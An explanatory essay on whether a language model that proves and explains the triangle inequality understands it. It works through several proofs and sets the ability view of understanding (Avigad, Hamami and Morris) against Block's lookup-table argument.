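# Does an AI model that can prove a theorem and explain it in several ways understand it?

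## The triangle inequality, and what there is to understand about it

The triangle inequality is the theorem that any side of a triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can prove this theorem, restate it, and explain it to a child or a graduate student. People still disagree about whether such a model understands it. The doubts that could remain after a correct proof and several good explanations depend on what there is to understand about the theorem. There is a surprising amount to understand for a theorem this short.

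### The theorem in four settings

Euclid's version of the triangle inequality, Proposition 20 in Book I of the *Elements*, is that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. Sticks of length 3, 4 and 5 make a triangle, but sticks of length 2, 3 and 6 don't, because the two short ones laid end to end are shorter than the long one. Lengths 2, 3 and 5 are the borderline case, a flat triangle whose short sides add up to exactly the long side. Modern statements usually include flat triangles, so they use "at most" where Euclid has "less than". Trinity College Dublin's *Euclid, Elements of Geometry, Book I, Proposition 20* points out that it also follows that the difference of two sides is less than the third. If two sides measure 3 and 5, for example, the third is between 2 and 8.

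**Real numbers.** The absolute value |x| of a number is its distance from zero, so |5| and |−5| are both 5. For any two numbers x and y,

|x + y| ≤ |x| + |y|.

With 3 and 5, both sides come to 8. With 3 and −5, the left side is 2 and the right side is still 8. Equality holds exactly when xy ≥ 0, which means that the numbers have the same sign or that one of them is zero. (There is no visible triangle here, only a walker on a line who loses ground by turning back.)

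**Vectors.** A vector is an arrow with a length and a direction. To add v to u, put the tail of v at the tip of u; the sum u + v runs from the start of u to the end of v, and the three arrows form the sides of a triangle. If ‖u‖ stands for the length of u, then

‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖,

with equality exactly when one vector is a non-negative multiple of the other, so that the arrows point the same way or one of them has length zero.

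**Distances.** Here mathematicians turn the theorem into an axiom. They do not count a rule d for measuring how far apart things are as a distance unless, for any A, B and C,

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

The rule must also be symmetric and give zero only for the distance from a thing to itself. For ordinary distance, equality holds exactly when B lies on the segment from A to C, as notes from UC Riverside explain. Other distances have different cases of equality. In a city where people can move only along a square grid of streets, going one block east and then one block north is a shortest route, even though the corner where it turns is not on the straight line between the endpoints.

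### Three proofs

Clark University's *Proposition 20* gives Euclid's proof, along with the earlier results behind each step. To show that sides BA and AC of a triangle ABC are together longer than BC, the proof straightens the bent path from B through A to C into a single line.

1. Extend the side BA beyond A to a point D, chosen so that AD is as long as AC. The segment BD now has length BA + AC.
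2. Draw the line DC. Triangle ADC has two equal sides, AD and AC, so the angles facing them are equal as well (Proposition 5). That is, angle ACD equals angle ADC.
3. Angle ACD is only a part of angle BCD. So angle BCD is greater than angle ACD, and therefore greater than angle ADC, which is the same angle as BDC.
4. In any triangle the greater angle faces the longer side (Proposition 19). In triangle BCD, the side BD faces the angle at C and the side BC faces the angle at D. So BD is longer than BC, and BD is BA + AC.

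The same construction works for the other two pairs of sides.

For real numbers, CUHK's *Absolute Value and Triangle Inequality for the Reals* compares the squares of the two sides, since squaring gets rid of the absolute value signs: |x|² is just x². Then

(|x| + |y|)² − |x + y|² = (x² + 2|x||y| + y²) − (x² + 2xy + y²) = 2(|xy| − xy).

No number is greater than its absolute value, so the right-hand side is never negative, and |x + y|² is at most (|x| + |y|)². Since |x + y| and |x| + |y| are both nonnegative, taking square roots gives |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y|. The proof also shows that equality holds exactly when |xy| = xy, that is, when xy ≥ 0.

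The vector proof needs one more tool, the inner product ⟨u, v⟩. For arrows in the plane, one multiplies matching coordinates and adds, so the inner product of (3, 4) and (2, 0) is 3·2 + 4·0 = 6. The inner product of a vector with itself is the square of its length. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is the statement that

|⟨u, v⟩| ≤ ‖u‖ ‖v‖,

with equality exactly when one vector is a multiple of the other. Notes from Clark University trace it to Cauchy in 1821 and add that it holds in any number of dimensions. Granted that inequality, the proof in Axler's *Inner Products and Norms, part 2* comes down, for real vectors, to expanding a square:

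‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + 2⟨u, v⟩ + ‖v‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + 2‖u‖‖v‖ + ‖v‖² = (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)².

Taking square roots completes the proof. The argument is the same as for numbers, with ⟨u, v⟩ in place of xy. The only difficult part is the middle step, which was trivial for numbers but requires the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for vectors.

### The straight line as the shortest path

Most people would explain the inequality to a child without using any of this. A person can walk from B to C directly or by way of A, and the route through A cannot be shorter, because a straight line is the shortest path between two points.

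This is an excellent picture, but it is a problematic argument because mathematicians usually derive the fact about shortest paths *from* the triangle inequality. If we cut off the corners of a path made of straight pieces one at a time, the triangle inequality implies that no cut makes the path longer, and the last cut leaves the straight segment. Curved paths take more work. Their length is defined using chains of straight segments with corners on the curve, and every such chain is at least as long as the direct route. So a person who offers "a straight line is the shortest path" as the reason for the triangle inequality has the usual order of proof backwards, unless they have a separate reason to believe that a straight line is shortest.

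The French mathematician Poincaré (1908), in *Mathematical Definitions and Teaching*, thought that a proper proof of the shortest-path property was too delicate for secondary schools. He suggested showing pupils that a good ruler fits against a stretched thread. The thread gives a separate, experimental reason to believe the property.

### Four things one may understand

Avigad (2026) observes in *Mathematical Understanding* that mathematicians speak of understanding theorems, proofs, definitions, diagrams, methods and concepts. Hamami and Morris (2024) mention in *Understanding in mathematics* a related distinction in philosophy between understanding that something is so, understanding why it is so, and understanding an object. For the triangle inequality, it is useful to distinguish understanding that the theorem is true, understanding a given proof of it, understanding why it is true,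 and understanding the concept of distance behind it.

The easiest of the four things to understand is **that the theorem is true**. Proclus, in *The Commentaries of Proclus on the First Book of Euclid's Elements*, reports that the Epicureans thought it plain even to an ass. If a hungry ass stands at one end of a side of a triangle and there is grass at the other, the ass will walk along that side and not around the other two. Proclus replied that the theorem is plain to the senses but not yet to science, just as everyone can feel that fire warms but it takes some inquiry to find out how.

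**A given proof.** A person can believe the theorem without knowing a proof, and can even check a proof from beginning to end without understanding it. Poincaré wrote that for some people, understanding a proof means examining each step in turn and finding it correct, but that most also want to know why the steps "link together in this order rather than another".

The vector proof shows what he had in mind, once one asks for a proof of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality on which it rests. Here is a short one, from NYU's *Proof of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality*. Suppose that v is not the zero vector (if it is, both sides are zero). Let q = ⟨u, v⟩/‖v‖², and let w = u − qv. The square of a length is never negative, so

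0 ≤ ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² − 2q⟨u, v⟩ + q²‖v‖² = ‖u‖² − ⟨u, v⟩²/‖v‖².

Hence ⟨u, v⟩² ≤ ‖u‖²‖v‖², and taking square roots gives the result.

Anyone comfortable with school algebra can verify this in a couple of minutes. Many will be convinced without understanding why the result is true or why q has that value. The note's author calls the proof not very insightful, because the value of q is "pulled out of a hat".

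The choice of q does have a geometric idea behind it, though. If light falls at right angles onto the line through v, then qv is the shadow that u casts on that line, and w joins the tip of the shadow to the tip of u. With u = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), q is 3/2, the shadow is (3, 0) and w is (0, 4). These vectors form a right-angled triangle with u as its longest side, so the shadow, of length 3, is no longer than u, of length 5. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is this fact about shadows, multiplied through by the length of v. A reader who has checked every line of the algebra may not see this, and would then be stuck if asked to find q unaided.

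Hamami and Morris propose an account of what the line-by-line checker lacks. On their view, understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it: the reader recovers the tree of goals and subgoals, and can also reproduce the reasoning that led from each goal to the next. In Euclid's proof, the goal is to compare BA + AC with BC, but no single line in the figure has length BA + AC. Euclid therefore constructs one, BD, by choosing D so that AD = AC. The problem is now to compare two sides of one triangle, and Proposition 19 reduces this to comparing two angles. Setting AD = AC gives BD the right length and also creates a triangle with two equal sides, which settles the comparison of the angles. Someone who sees that the choice of D achieves both could probably have found the proof, or could at least rebuild it after forgetting the details.

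Finished proofs tend to leave this sort of thing out. UBC's *Absolute values and the triangle inequality*, a section of an introductory textbook, is unusual in including the scratch work. It first splits the problem by the signs of x and y, which gets messy when the signs differ, so it starts again with the sign of x + y. The proof it then writes up has two short cases and doesn't mention the first attempt.

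Education researchers have tried to break understanding of a proof into parts they can test. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) presents a model by Mejía-Ramos and colleagues whose dimensions include knowing what the terms mean, seeing how each claim follows, seeing how the parts fit together, and applying the method in a different context. Euclid's method also applies to a problem posed by Heron of Alexandria, who asked for the shortest route from a point A to a line and then to a point B on the same side of it. If we reflect B in the line to get B′, every route from A to B via the line is as long as a route from A to B′, and by the triangle inequality the shortest of those is straight. Like Euclid's proof, this solution unfolds a bent path to compare it with a straight one. A student who could recite Proposition 20 but didn't recognize its method in Heron's problem would have missed part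 of what the proof offers.

According to research reviewed in *Explorable Proofs* (2026), expert readers look for the big picture and for reusable methods, and they test claims on examples. Novices are more likely to stay with the abstract argument without ever plugging in numbers.

**Why it is true.** Avigad remarks that if proofs served only to establish that theorems are true, it would be hard to explain why mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of old theorems. Proclus already had several proofs of the triangle inequality. One, which he credits to Heron and the followers of Porphyry, leaves the sides as they are and divides the base instead. The line that bisects the angle at A meets BC at E. Angle AEC is an exterior angle of triangle ABE, so it is greater than the interior angle BAE, and therefore greater than angle EAC, which equals BAE. In triangle AEC, the greater angle is opposite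 the longer side, so AC is longer than EC. In the same way, AB is longer than BE. Adding the two results shows that AB and AC together are longer than BC.

This proof and Euclid's establish the same theorem, but they suggest different reasons why it holds. In Euclid's proof, the bent path reaches further than BC once it is straightened. In Heron's, each side is longer than the piece of the base next to it. The squaring proof is quick and certain, but it leaves some readers feeling that they haven't been given a reason. Philosophers have argued about whether that feeling corresponds to anything real since the 1970s, when Mark Steiner distinguished explanatory proofs from non-explanatory ones. Either way, a person can know a proof by heart and still have little to say when asked why the theorem holds.

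**The concept of distance.** In the abstract setting, where there are no angles to compare and nothing to square, the inequality follows from an idea of what distance is. If the distance between two things is the length of the shortest route between them, then the distance from A to C can't be more than the length of a route through B, because that is one of the routes from A to C.

The idea of a shortest route still makes sense without straight lines. For example, we can define the distance between two words of equal length as the number of letters we have to change to turn one into the other. It takes one change to get from "cat" to "cot" and another to get from "cot" to "cut", but only one to get directly from "cat" to "cut", because the detour changes the same letter twice. Getting from "cat" to "dot" takes two changes whether we go directly or through "cot", so in that case the two sides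 of the inequality are equal.

The theory of limits also relies heavily on the axiom. For example, if two terms of a sequence each lie within a hundredth of the limit, the triangle inequality implies that they lie within two hundredths of each other. Someone who grasps the concept can see why mathematicians insist on the axiom, and can judge whether a proposed measure satisfies it, as the interval between events in special relativity does not. A person can know the theorem about triangles, and even a proof of it, without being able to do these things. Conversely, a student of metric spaces may use the axiom fluently without ever having seen Euclid's argument.

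### Language models, formal proofs and behavioural tests

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers train it to predict text. The network reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, and training adjusts the parameters to make the real continuation more probable. To produce text, a program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers then usually train the model further on answering questions and following instructions. Nobody writes the rules of geometry into it. According to Avigad, whatever rules and representations the network relies on are spread across its parameters and impossible to describe explicitly.

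Early models began their answer straight away. Around 2022, researchers found that the same models did much better on mathematical problems when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Even just adding "let's think step by step" helped. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what are called reasoning models. These are trained to write out their working at length, in a "chain of thought", before they answer. They can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, somewhat as the UBC textbook does in its scratch work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, a few months later. Since then AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, and Avigad, writing in April 2026, describes systems that produce new mathematical results with only modest guidance from users. The triangle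 inequality is not a hard problem for these systems, but people disagree about what their success with it shows.

Nobody has to take a model's proof on trust, either. A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a program can check every step, and the most widely used program for writing and checking such proofs is Lean. Ordinary proofs leave gaps for the reader to fill. In step 3 of Euclid's argument, for example, the reader sees from the diagram that angle ACD is part of angle BCD. Avigad has studied such diagrammatic steps, which occur throughout the *Elements*, with Edward Dean and John Mumma. A proof in Lean can't rely on a diagram, so a formal version of Euclid's argument would have to justify step 3 from axioms or earlier theorems.

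This strictness makes Lean useful for training. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, a system that solved Olympiad problems, by having a model repeatedly construct proofs in Lean and learn from which ones passed, with no human judge. Lean's check is the mechanical version of Poincaré's step-by-step examination. A pass establishes that the proof is correct, but many authors, Avigad notes, hold that formal proofs do not convey the understanding that ordinary ones do. For a theorem this basic, a pass may be even weaker evidence of understanding than usual, because Lean's standard mathematics library already contains the triangle inequality and a valid formal proof can consist of citing it by name.

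A behavioural test covers only what a system answers, not how it produces the answer. Examples include a school examination, a conversation in which someone asks a model to explain the theorem to a child, and the Epicureans' experiment with the ass. Avigad reports that cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between accounts of thinking in terms of outward behaviour and accounts in terms of the inner states that produce it.

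Teachers rely on behavioural tests all the time, and there is some evidence that explaining and understanding go together in students. *Mathematical Proofs 101* describes a 2014 study in which Hodds, Alcock and Inglis taught students to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines or what they already knew. The trained students gave better explanations and scored significantly higher on a comprehension test. The match is not perfect even in people. Poincaré had heard the complaint that written examinations would shut out very good students who had mastered the whole course but could not apply it at all. He answered that such students understand only in the sense that they can follow the steps, and that he preferred "those who understand completely".

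## The view that understanding is a set of abilities, which a machine can have

If a teacher is asked what she means when she says that a student understands complex analysis, she will probably talk about the problems he can solve, the arguments he can carry out, and the theorems he can state and apply correctly. Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts this kind of answer. In his view, to understand a piece of mathematics is to have a set of abilities to reason about it, and a theory of mathematical understanding only has to describe those abilities. On this view, Poincaré's students, who had mastered the course but couldn't apply it, had some of the abilities but not the rest.

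This view is the most direct way to argue that a machine can understand. Avigad allows that students, expert mathematicians, symbolic algorithms, neural networks and communities of researchers could all have such abilities. He leaves it to other disciplines to find out how each implements them. His account therefore doesn't limit understanding to brains, and whether a given model understands the triangle inequality depends on which abilities it has.

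### What the account explains

One of Avigad's examples is the concept of a group. A group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them to get a member of the collection. Changing the brackets in a longer combination must not change the result, one element must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers, including the negative ones, form a group under addition, but the positive whole numbers alone don't, because adding any of them can't undo adding 5.

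A student can memorise the definition of a group in a few minutes without understanding the concept, and seeing more and more groups won't be enough either. Avigad suggests that when we say someone understands groups, we mean that they can state the definition, come up with examples and recognise them, tell different types of group apart, apply theorems about groups, "and so on". The list is open-ended, and an expert's is longer than a student's. He thinks this open-endedness supports the account, because our ordinary talk about concepts is vague in the same way.

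The account also helps to say what one proof offers that another doesn't. The Greek mathematician Diophantus noted that 5 is 2² + 1², that 13 is 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, in fact in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². This always happens. If x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², with a, b, c and d whole numbers, then

xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out both sides and confirm this. The calculation is a complete proof, but Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious.

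His second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Since −i is also a square root of −1, a correct calculation with these numbers stays correct if we replace i by −i throughout. Write α′ for the number we get from α by this replacement. Then (αβ)′ = α′β′. Now define the norm of α = a + bi as

N(α) = αα′ = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b².

The sums of two squares are exactly the norms, and

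N(αβ) = (αβ)(αβ)′ = (αα′)(ββ′) = N(α)N(β).

So a product of two norms is a norm, which is what we wanted to prove.

Avigad reports that people who see this proof for the first time typically have an aha moment. On the ability account, whether they understand it depends on what they can do afterwards. They can find both ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares, by multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i to get 4 + 7i, and by 3 − 2i to get 8 − i. They can also replace i with a square root of −2 and, with little extra work, get the matching theorem for numbers of the form a² + 2b². For example, 3 and 11 have this form, and so does their product 33, which is 5² + 2·2². Someone who had only checked the first identity would have to discover a new identity to prove the second theorem.

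### Knowing how, and understanding why

Avigad relates this way of thinking to a distinction that the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in the 1940s between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. Ryle described a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher could tell him that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. But the pupil can accept this too and still not see how to get from everything he has accepted to the conclusion. However many facts the teacher adds, the pupil has to make the step himself. If Ryle is right, following even a short proof takes an ability that knowing more facts can't replace.

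The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities that go with understanding *why* something is so. Suppose that p is true because of q. On her account, someone who understands why p is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can conclude that p when they learn that q, and give q as the reason when they learn that p. They can also draw such conclusions and give such reasons in similar cases.

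For instance, let p be the fact that |3 + (−5)| is smaller than |3| + |−5|, and let q be the fact that the two numbers have opposite signs and so partly cancel. Someone who understands that p because of q should be able to tell from the signs alone whether the two sides will be equal for two other non-zero numbers. They should also be able to explain why the lengths of the vectors (3, 4) and (2, 0) add up to 7 while their sum has a length of only about 6.4. The reason is similar, since the vectors point in different directions. A person who merely believes that p because of q, perhaps from reading it in a textbook, could repeat the explanation and still fail at both tasks.

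Philosophers disagree about whether Hills lists the right abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that her account of moral understanding is too narrow, partly because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. But the article's rival account also treats moral understanding as an ability, the ability to know right from wrong. First-hand experience also seems to matter much less for a theorem about distances than for ethics.

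### From checking a proof to understanding it

Poincaré wrote that the steps of a proof seem "engendered by caprice" to most people until they can see how a mind with a goal would have arrived at them. Several authors have since tried to say what a reader must be able to do for the steps to stop seeming arbitrary.

Morris's *Motivated Proofs* starts from the mathematician George Pólya's view that we want to see that each step of a proof is correct and how it advances the argument. Morris adds that we want to see where the step comes from. Her later article of the same title (2019) uses this to define a proof as motivated if mathematicians can identify the task of each step and where it could reasonably have come from.

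The short proof of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is a good illustration. The picture of a shadow is one place where its number q could have come from, and algebra offers another. The proof begins with the remark that ‖u − qv‖² is never negative. But this is so for *every* number q, which means that every q gives us a true inequality, and we may as well look for the strongest one. That is the one for which

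‖u‖² − 2q⟨u, v⟩ + q²‖v‖²

is as small as possible. Anyone who can find the lowest point of a parabola will get q = ⟨u, v⟩/‖v‖². With u = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), for instance, the expression is 25 − 12q + 4q², and its lowest point is at q = 3/2. None of this makes the proof any more correct than it was, but a reader who knows it could have found q without help.

Most published mathematics omits such remarks. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, complains of definitions and lemmas that seem to come out of nowhere and prove useful only much later. He considers this a problem both for AI systems trained on the literature and for people learning to do research. The literature contains many steps but comparatively few reasons for them, so we shouldn't assume that a model that can produce a step can also explain where it comes from.

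Hamami and Morris identify understanding a proof with rebuilding the plan behind it, and they stress how much this differs from checking the proof. For example, a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n might deal first with even n, then with odd n, and then combine the two cases. A checker goes through the lines in order. Someone rebuilding the plan starts with the decision to split the problem into two cases, which also explains why the last line combines them. They compare this to planning a flight, where choosing a bus to the airport is one of the last decisions a traveller makes but one of the first she acts on.

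They also use the account to diagnose failures. Their main example is James McKay's 1959 proof of Cauchy's theorem that if a prime p divides the number of elements of a finite group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of p, where 1 is the element that leaves everything unchanged. McKay takes all lists of p elements whose product is 1 and counts them in two ways. The proof is easy to check, but a reader may well wonder how anyone thought of those lists.

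The case p = 2 makes it clearer. If each element is paired with its inverse, the elements left without a partner are those that are their own inverses, which are exactly the solutions of x² = 1. If the group has an even number of elements, the number without a partner must also be even. McKay's lists extend this pairing from two elements at a time to p. McKay gave a version of this hint in his introduction, and Hamami and Morris argue that it helps because it lets readers reproduce the decision to use the lists.

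### The abilities for the triangle inequality

In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that we might mean when we say someone understands a proof. Hamami and Morris reprint the list. The abilities include answering a sceptic's challenges, giving an overview, explaining why certain steps are natural, recasting the proof in different terms, and saying where each hypothesis is needed. The table below gives a shorter list for the triangle inequality, which also reflects Hills's emphasis on new cases. The last column applies to a model when all we know is that it proves the theorem and explains it in several ways.

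| Ability | Example | Do the proof and the explanations cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| State it | Give the inequality for numbers, vectors or distances | Yes |
| Prove it | Give Euclid's proof, or the proof by squaring | Yes |
| Say why each step is there | Explain that squaring gets rid of the absolute value signs | In part; one can explain a theorem well without explaining its proof |
| Recognise instances | A ship is 30 km from one lighthouse, which is 50 km from another. How close can the ship be to the second? | No |
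| Spot a false use | "A direct flight can't cost more than two connecting flights, by the triangle inequality" | No |
| Adapt the proof | Turn the proof about a sum of two numbers into one about a difference | No |

In the lighthouse problem, the ship and the lighthouses are the corners of a triangle (possibly a flat one), though the problem doesn't mention a triangle. The answer is 20 km. The argument about flights treats a fare as if it were a distance, but airlines often charge more for a direct flight than for two connecting ones.

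False uses turn up in algebra too. A student who simply changes the plus signs to minus signs gets |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y|. For x = 3 and y = 5, this would mean that 2 is at most −2. A correct version for differences is

||x| − |y|| ≤ |x − y|,

and we can adapt the squaring proof to get it. Subtracting the square of the left side from the square of the right side gives

(x − y)² − (|x| − |y|)² = 2(|xy| − xy).

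This is the same remainder as in the original proof, and it is non-negative for the same reason. A person who understood what the squaring was for would probably try this first.

So the model's proof and explanations show only half of the abilities in the table, but they may also be evidence of the other half. Hamami and Morris wonder whether abilities such as recasting a proof, giving examples and drawing a diagram belong in an account of understanding a proof at all, since they seem mainly to reflect a person's general level in mathematics. But they also find it hard to see how anyone could recast a proof without first understanding it. If the same is true of models, several good explanations are strong indirect evidence that the model has the other abilities too. I think much of the disagreement about the model is over whether it is true of models.

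 Whether it is true of models is something that only tests can settle.

There is some early evidence about the last row. Hamami and Morris discuss NaturalProver, a language model from 2022 that Sean Welleck and colleagues built to write proofs from background theorems. It proved the triangle inequality for any number of complex numbers:

|z₁ + … + zₙ| ≤ |z₁| + … + |zₙ|.

The proof cites the theorem for two numbers, and gets from k numbers to k + 1 by treating the sum of the first k as a single number. One line needlessly repeats the line before it, but this does not affect the proof's validity. The developers say the model had seen no similar proof in training and had learned the format of proof by induction well enough to use it in a new context.

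Hamami and Morris presume that no planning went into this proof. They think that human readers can understand it all the same, by proceeding as if a planner had written it. But then the fact that readers can find a plan in a model's proof doesn't show that the model had one. (The presumption is less safe for today's reasoning models, with their long written working.)

### How many abilities are enough

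On this view, understanding comes in degrees. Hamami and Morris propose measuring how well a reader understands a proof by the share of its plan the reader has rebuilt, perhaps with extra weight for the harder decisions. Mathematicians rarely rebuild the whole plan, and the context determines how much is enough for us to say without qualification that someone understands. A ten-year-old who knows that a detour is never shorter, and can solve the lighthouse problem, understands the triangle inequality well enough for most purposes, but we would expect more of a university student.

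Because the threshold for understanding moves with the context, enthusiasts can lower it for models and sceptics can raise it. To keep the question from becoming empty, we can use the threshold that we already use for people. Teachers usually credit students with understanding the theorem after testing only a few of the six abilities in the table. If a model can do everything in the table as well as a good undergraduate, anyone who accepts the ability view but denies that the model understands needs to justify holding it to a higher standard than people.

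Someone can have an ability and still sometimes fail to use it. Good pianists play wrong notes, and people who understand a theorem make silly mistakes, especially when they are tired or in a hurry. So if a model gives a flawless proof of the triangle inequality and then agrees that sides of length 2, 3 and 6 make a triangle, that mistake alone doesn't show that it never understood the theorem.

We usually can't tell from one wrong answer whether the model lacks the ability or only slipped, so we have to ask more questions. If it corrects itself when asked to check, and gets the next twenty triangles right, the mistake was probably a slip. If it accepts impossible triangles whenever the longest side comes last, it has learned something narrower than the theorem. The comparison with human slips therefore counts in the model's favor only if its mistakes are scattered the way slips are. Chen,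 Grimm and colleagues, in their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, warn that performance can hide an ability that would show up under other conditions, and can also exceed the ability a system really has.

### Abilities and what lies behind them

Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, has a table of measured distances for certain times. The other, EQUATION, calculates ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on a particular test EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. If understanding were just doing well on the test, LOOK-UP would understand falling objects better.

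The ability view doesn't have this consequence, because an ability extends to cases that aren't on the test. For a time of 1.37 seconds, EQUATION gives about 9.2 metres, and LOOK-UP gives nothing unless its table includes that time. But any real test is finite, so to credit a system with a general ability we have to go beyond the answers we have seen. Chen and colleagues mention this as one reason researchers might want to look inside the system.

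Avigad would not object to that. He says his account is closer to one about the representations behind behaviour than to one about behaviour itself. He adds only that we can't separate representations from the processes that act on them. Abilities in his sense help explain performance, and some depend on others. Adding long numbers, for example, depends on adding single digits and keeping track of place value. Similarly, adapting the squaring proof would normally depend on knowing what the squaring is for. A model that produced the adapted proof without knowing this must have got it some other way, perhaps from memory.

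Correct answers are evidence of abilities, but how good the evidence is depends on what else could have produced the answers. On this account, then, passing a behavioural test doesn't automatically show understanding. It also doesn't matter whether neurons or parameters carry out the reasoning.

The journalist Robert Wright also argues for a qualified "yes", but bases his case on a comparison with the human brain. His Nonzero essay, *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, replies to the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room argument is meant to show that a computer could answer questions perfectly without understanding them. Wright sets aside whether machines have conscious experience, because we have no way of knowing. He proposes that to understand is to use information-processing structures that are functionally comparable to those critical to understanding in the human brain.

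Searle had argued that computers manipulate symbols without connecting them to meanings. Wright answers that a language model, during training, builds a kind of map on which words with similar meanings lie close together. Each word's position consists of thousands of numbers. His simplified version uses only two, for how deadly an animal is and how fast, and puts the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is therefore closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. Models that can process images also connect the word "apple" to the sight of an apple.

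Wright concludes that language models have "key elements" of understanding, though not all of them. He mentions an older model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son was. He treats this failure as a missing element that further progress may supply, not as a reason to deny the elements that models already have.

The map is a good answer to the claim that models have no connection to meaning at all, but it explains little about what understanding a theorem involves. A model may place "triangle inequality" close to "distance" and "Cauchy–Schwarz", which would help it talk about the subject. To find the mistake in |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y|, it also has to do something with the symbols, such as trying out some numbers. Wright's definition allows for such processes, but he acknowledges that we don't know much about how either brains or models process information, which makes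 the comparison difficult.

Avigad's account doesn't require comparing a model's workings with a brain's. If a model had every ability in the table but worked nothing like a brain, even at an abstract level, it would understand the triangle inequality on Avigad's account but not on Wright's definition.

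## The views that correct answers are never enough

LOOK-UP, the system with a table of falling distances, can't give the distance for 1.37 seconds because its table has no entry for that time. A complete table would fix this. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a conversation machine that worked the same way, with no gaps in its table, and argued that it would have no intelligence at all, although all its answers would be sensible. A year earlier John Searle had argued for a much stronger conclusion, that no computer understands anything merely by running a program.

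People often confuse Block's argument with Searle's, because both imply that even perfect answers don't prove understanding. But Block thinks it matters how a machine produces its answers, and that some machines might do it in the right way. Searle thinks running a program is never enough for understanding, however the program works.

### A machine that looks everything up

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* begins with the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Block first repairs two flaws in the test. Judges can be gullible, and an intelligent machine might fail for some irrelevant reason, so he drops the judge and asks only whether a machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. This standard is close to an ability view based only on answers. He then describes a machine that has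 this capacity but, in his opinion, no intelligence.

Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list. There are finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A large, well-funded team goes through them and keeps those that read as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. Block suggests that the team use whatever his Aunt Bertha would have said for those replies. The machine stores the strings the team keeps. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

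If the judge asks for a proof of the triangle inequality, the machine types one that somebody on the team stored in it. The judge can then ask for a version for a ten-year-old, whether sticks of length 2, 3 and 6 make a triangle, and why not. Each reply will fit what came before. For an hour, the machine would show all six abilities listed for the triangle inequality. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the programmer who thought of the pun deserves the credit.

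Block's other example is Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Once we know this, we no longer treat the brilliant moves as evidence of Jones's intelligence. Block thinks this is part of our ordinary concept of intelligence. We judge intelligence by performance, but we withdraw the judgement if the performance turns out to be copied from somebody else.

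Block's view allows for intelligent machines. He imagines that we meet Martians who talk and trade with us but whose minds process information quite differently from ours, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also expects that an intelligent machine, if we ever build one, will have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence will then be its own. A language model gets its abilities through a kind of learning, so Block's argument doesn't obviously count against it. But he doesn't say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, and admits that he can't say much about what that richness is.

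In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) questions even the view that the lookup table has no mental states. He points out that nobody has to write the table by hand. If scientists one day produce a program that models a human mind, a mechanical procedure could turn it into a table of its replies, as programmers sometimes speed up software by storing results in advance. The table would then be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Block could answer that the thinking happened while the procedure was filling in the table and that the machine now only replays it, but the thinking would still have happened in a machine.

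### Why the size of the table matters

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Messages of only 17 tokens are already about as numerous as that.

Most of these strings are gibberish, so the figure overstates the problem, but not by enough to matter. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses an estimate of about five bits of information per English word, which gives about 10¹¹³ reasonably likely paragraphs of 75 words, or 10³³ for every atom in the observable universe. That counts only single messages, and Block's rough figure for an hour of sensible conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

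Block knew about this objection and wasn't worried by it. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and his machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim like that. If someone defines a triangle as a shape with three corners that fits on a page, we can refute the definition with a triangle the size of a galaxy, even if no one can draw it.

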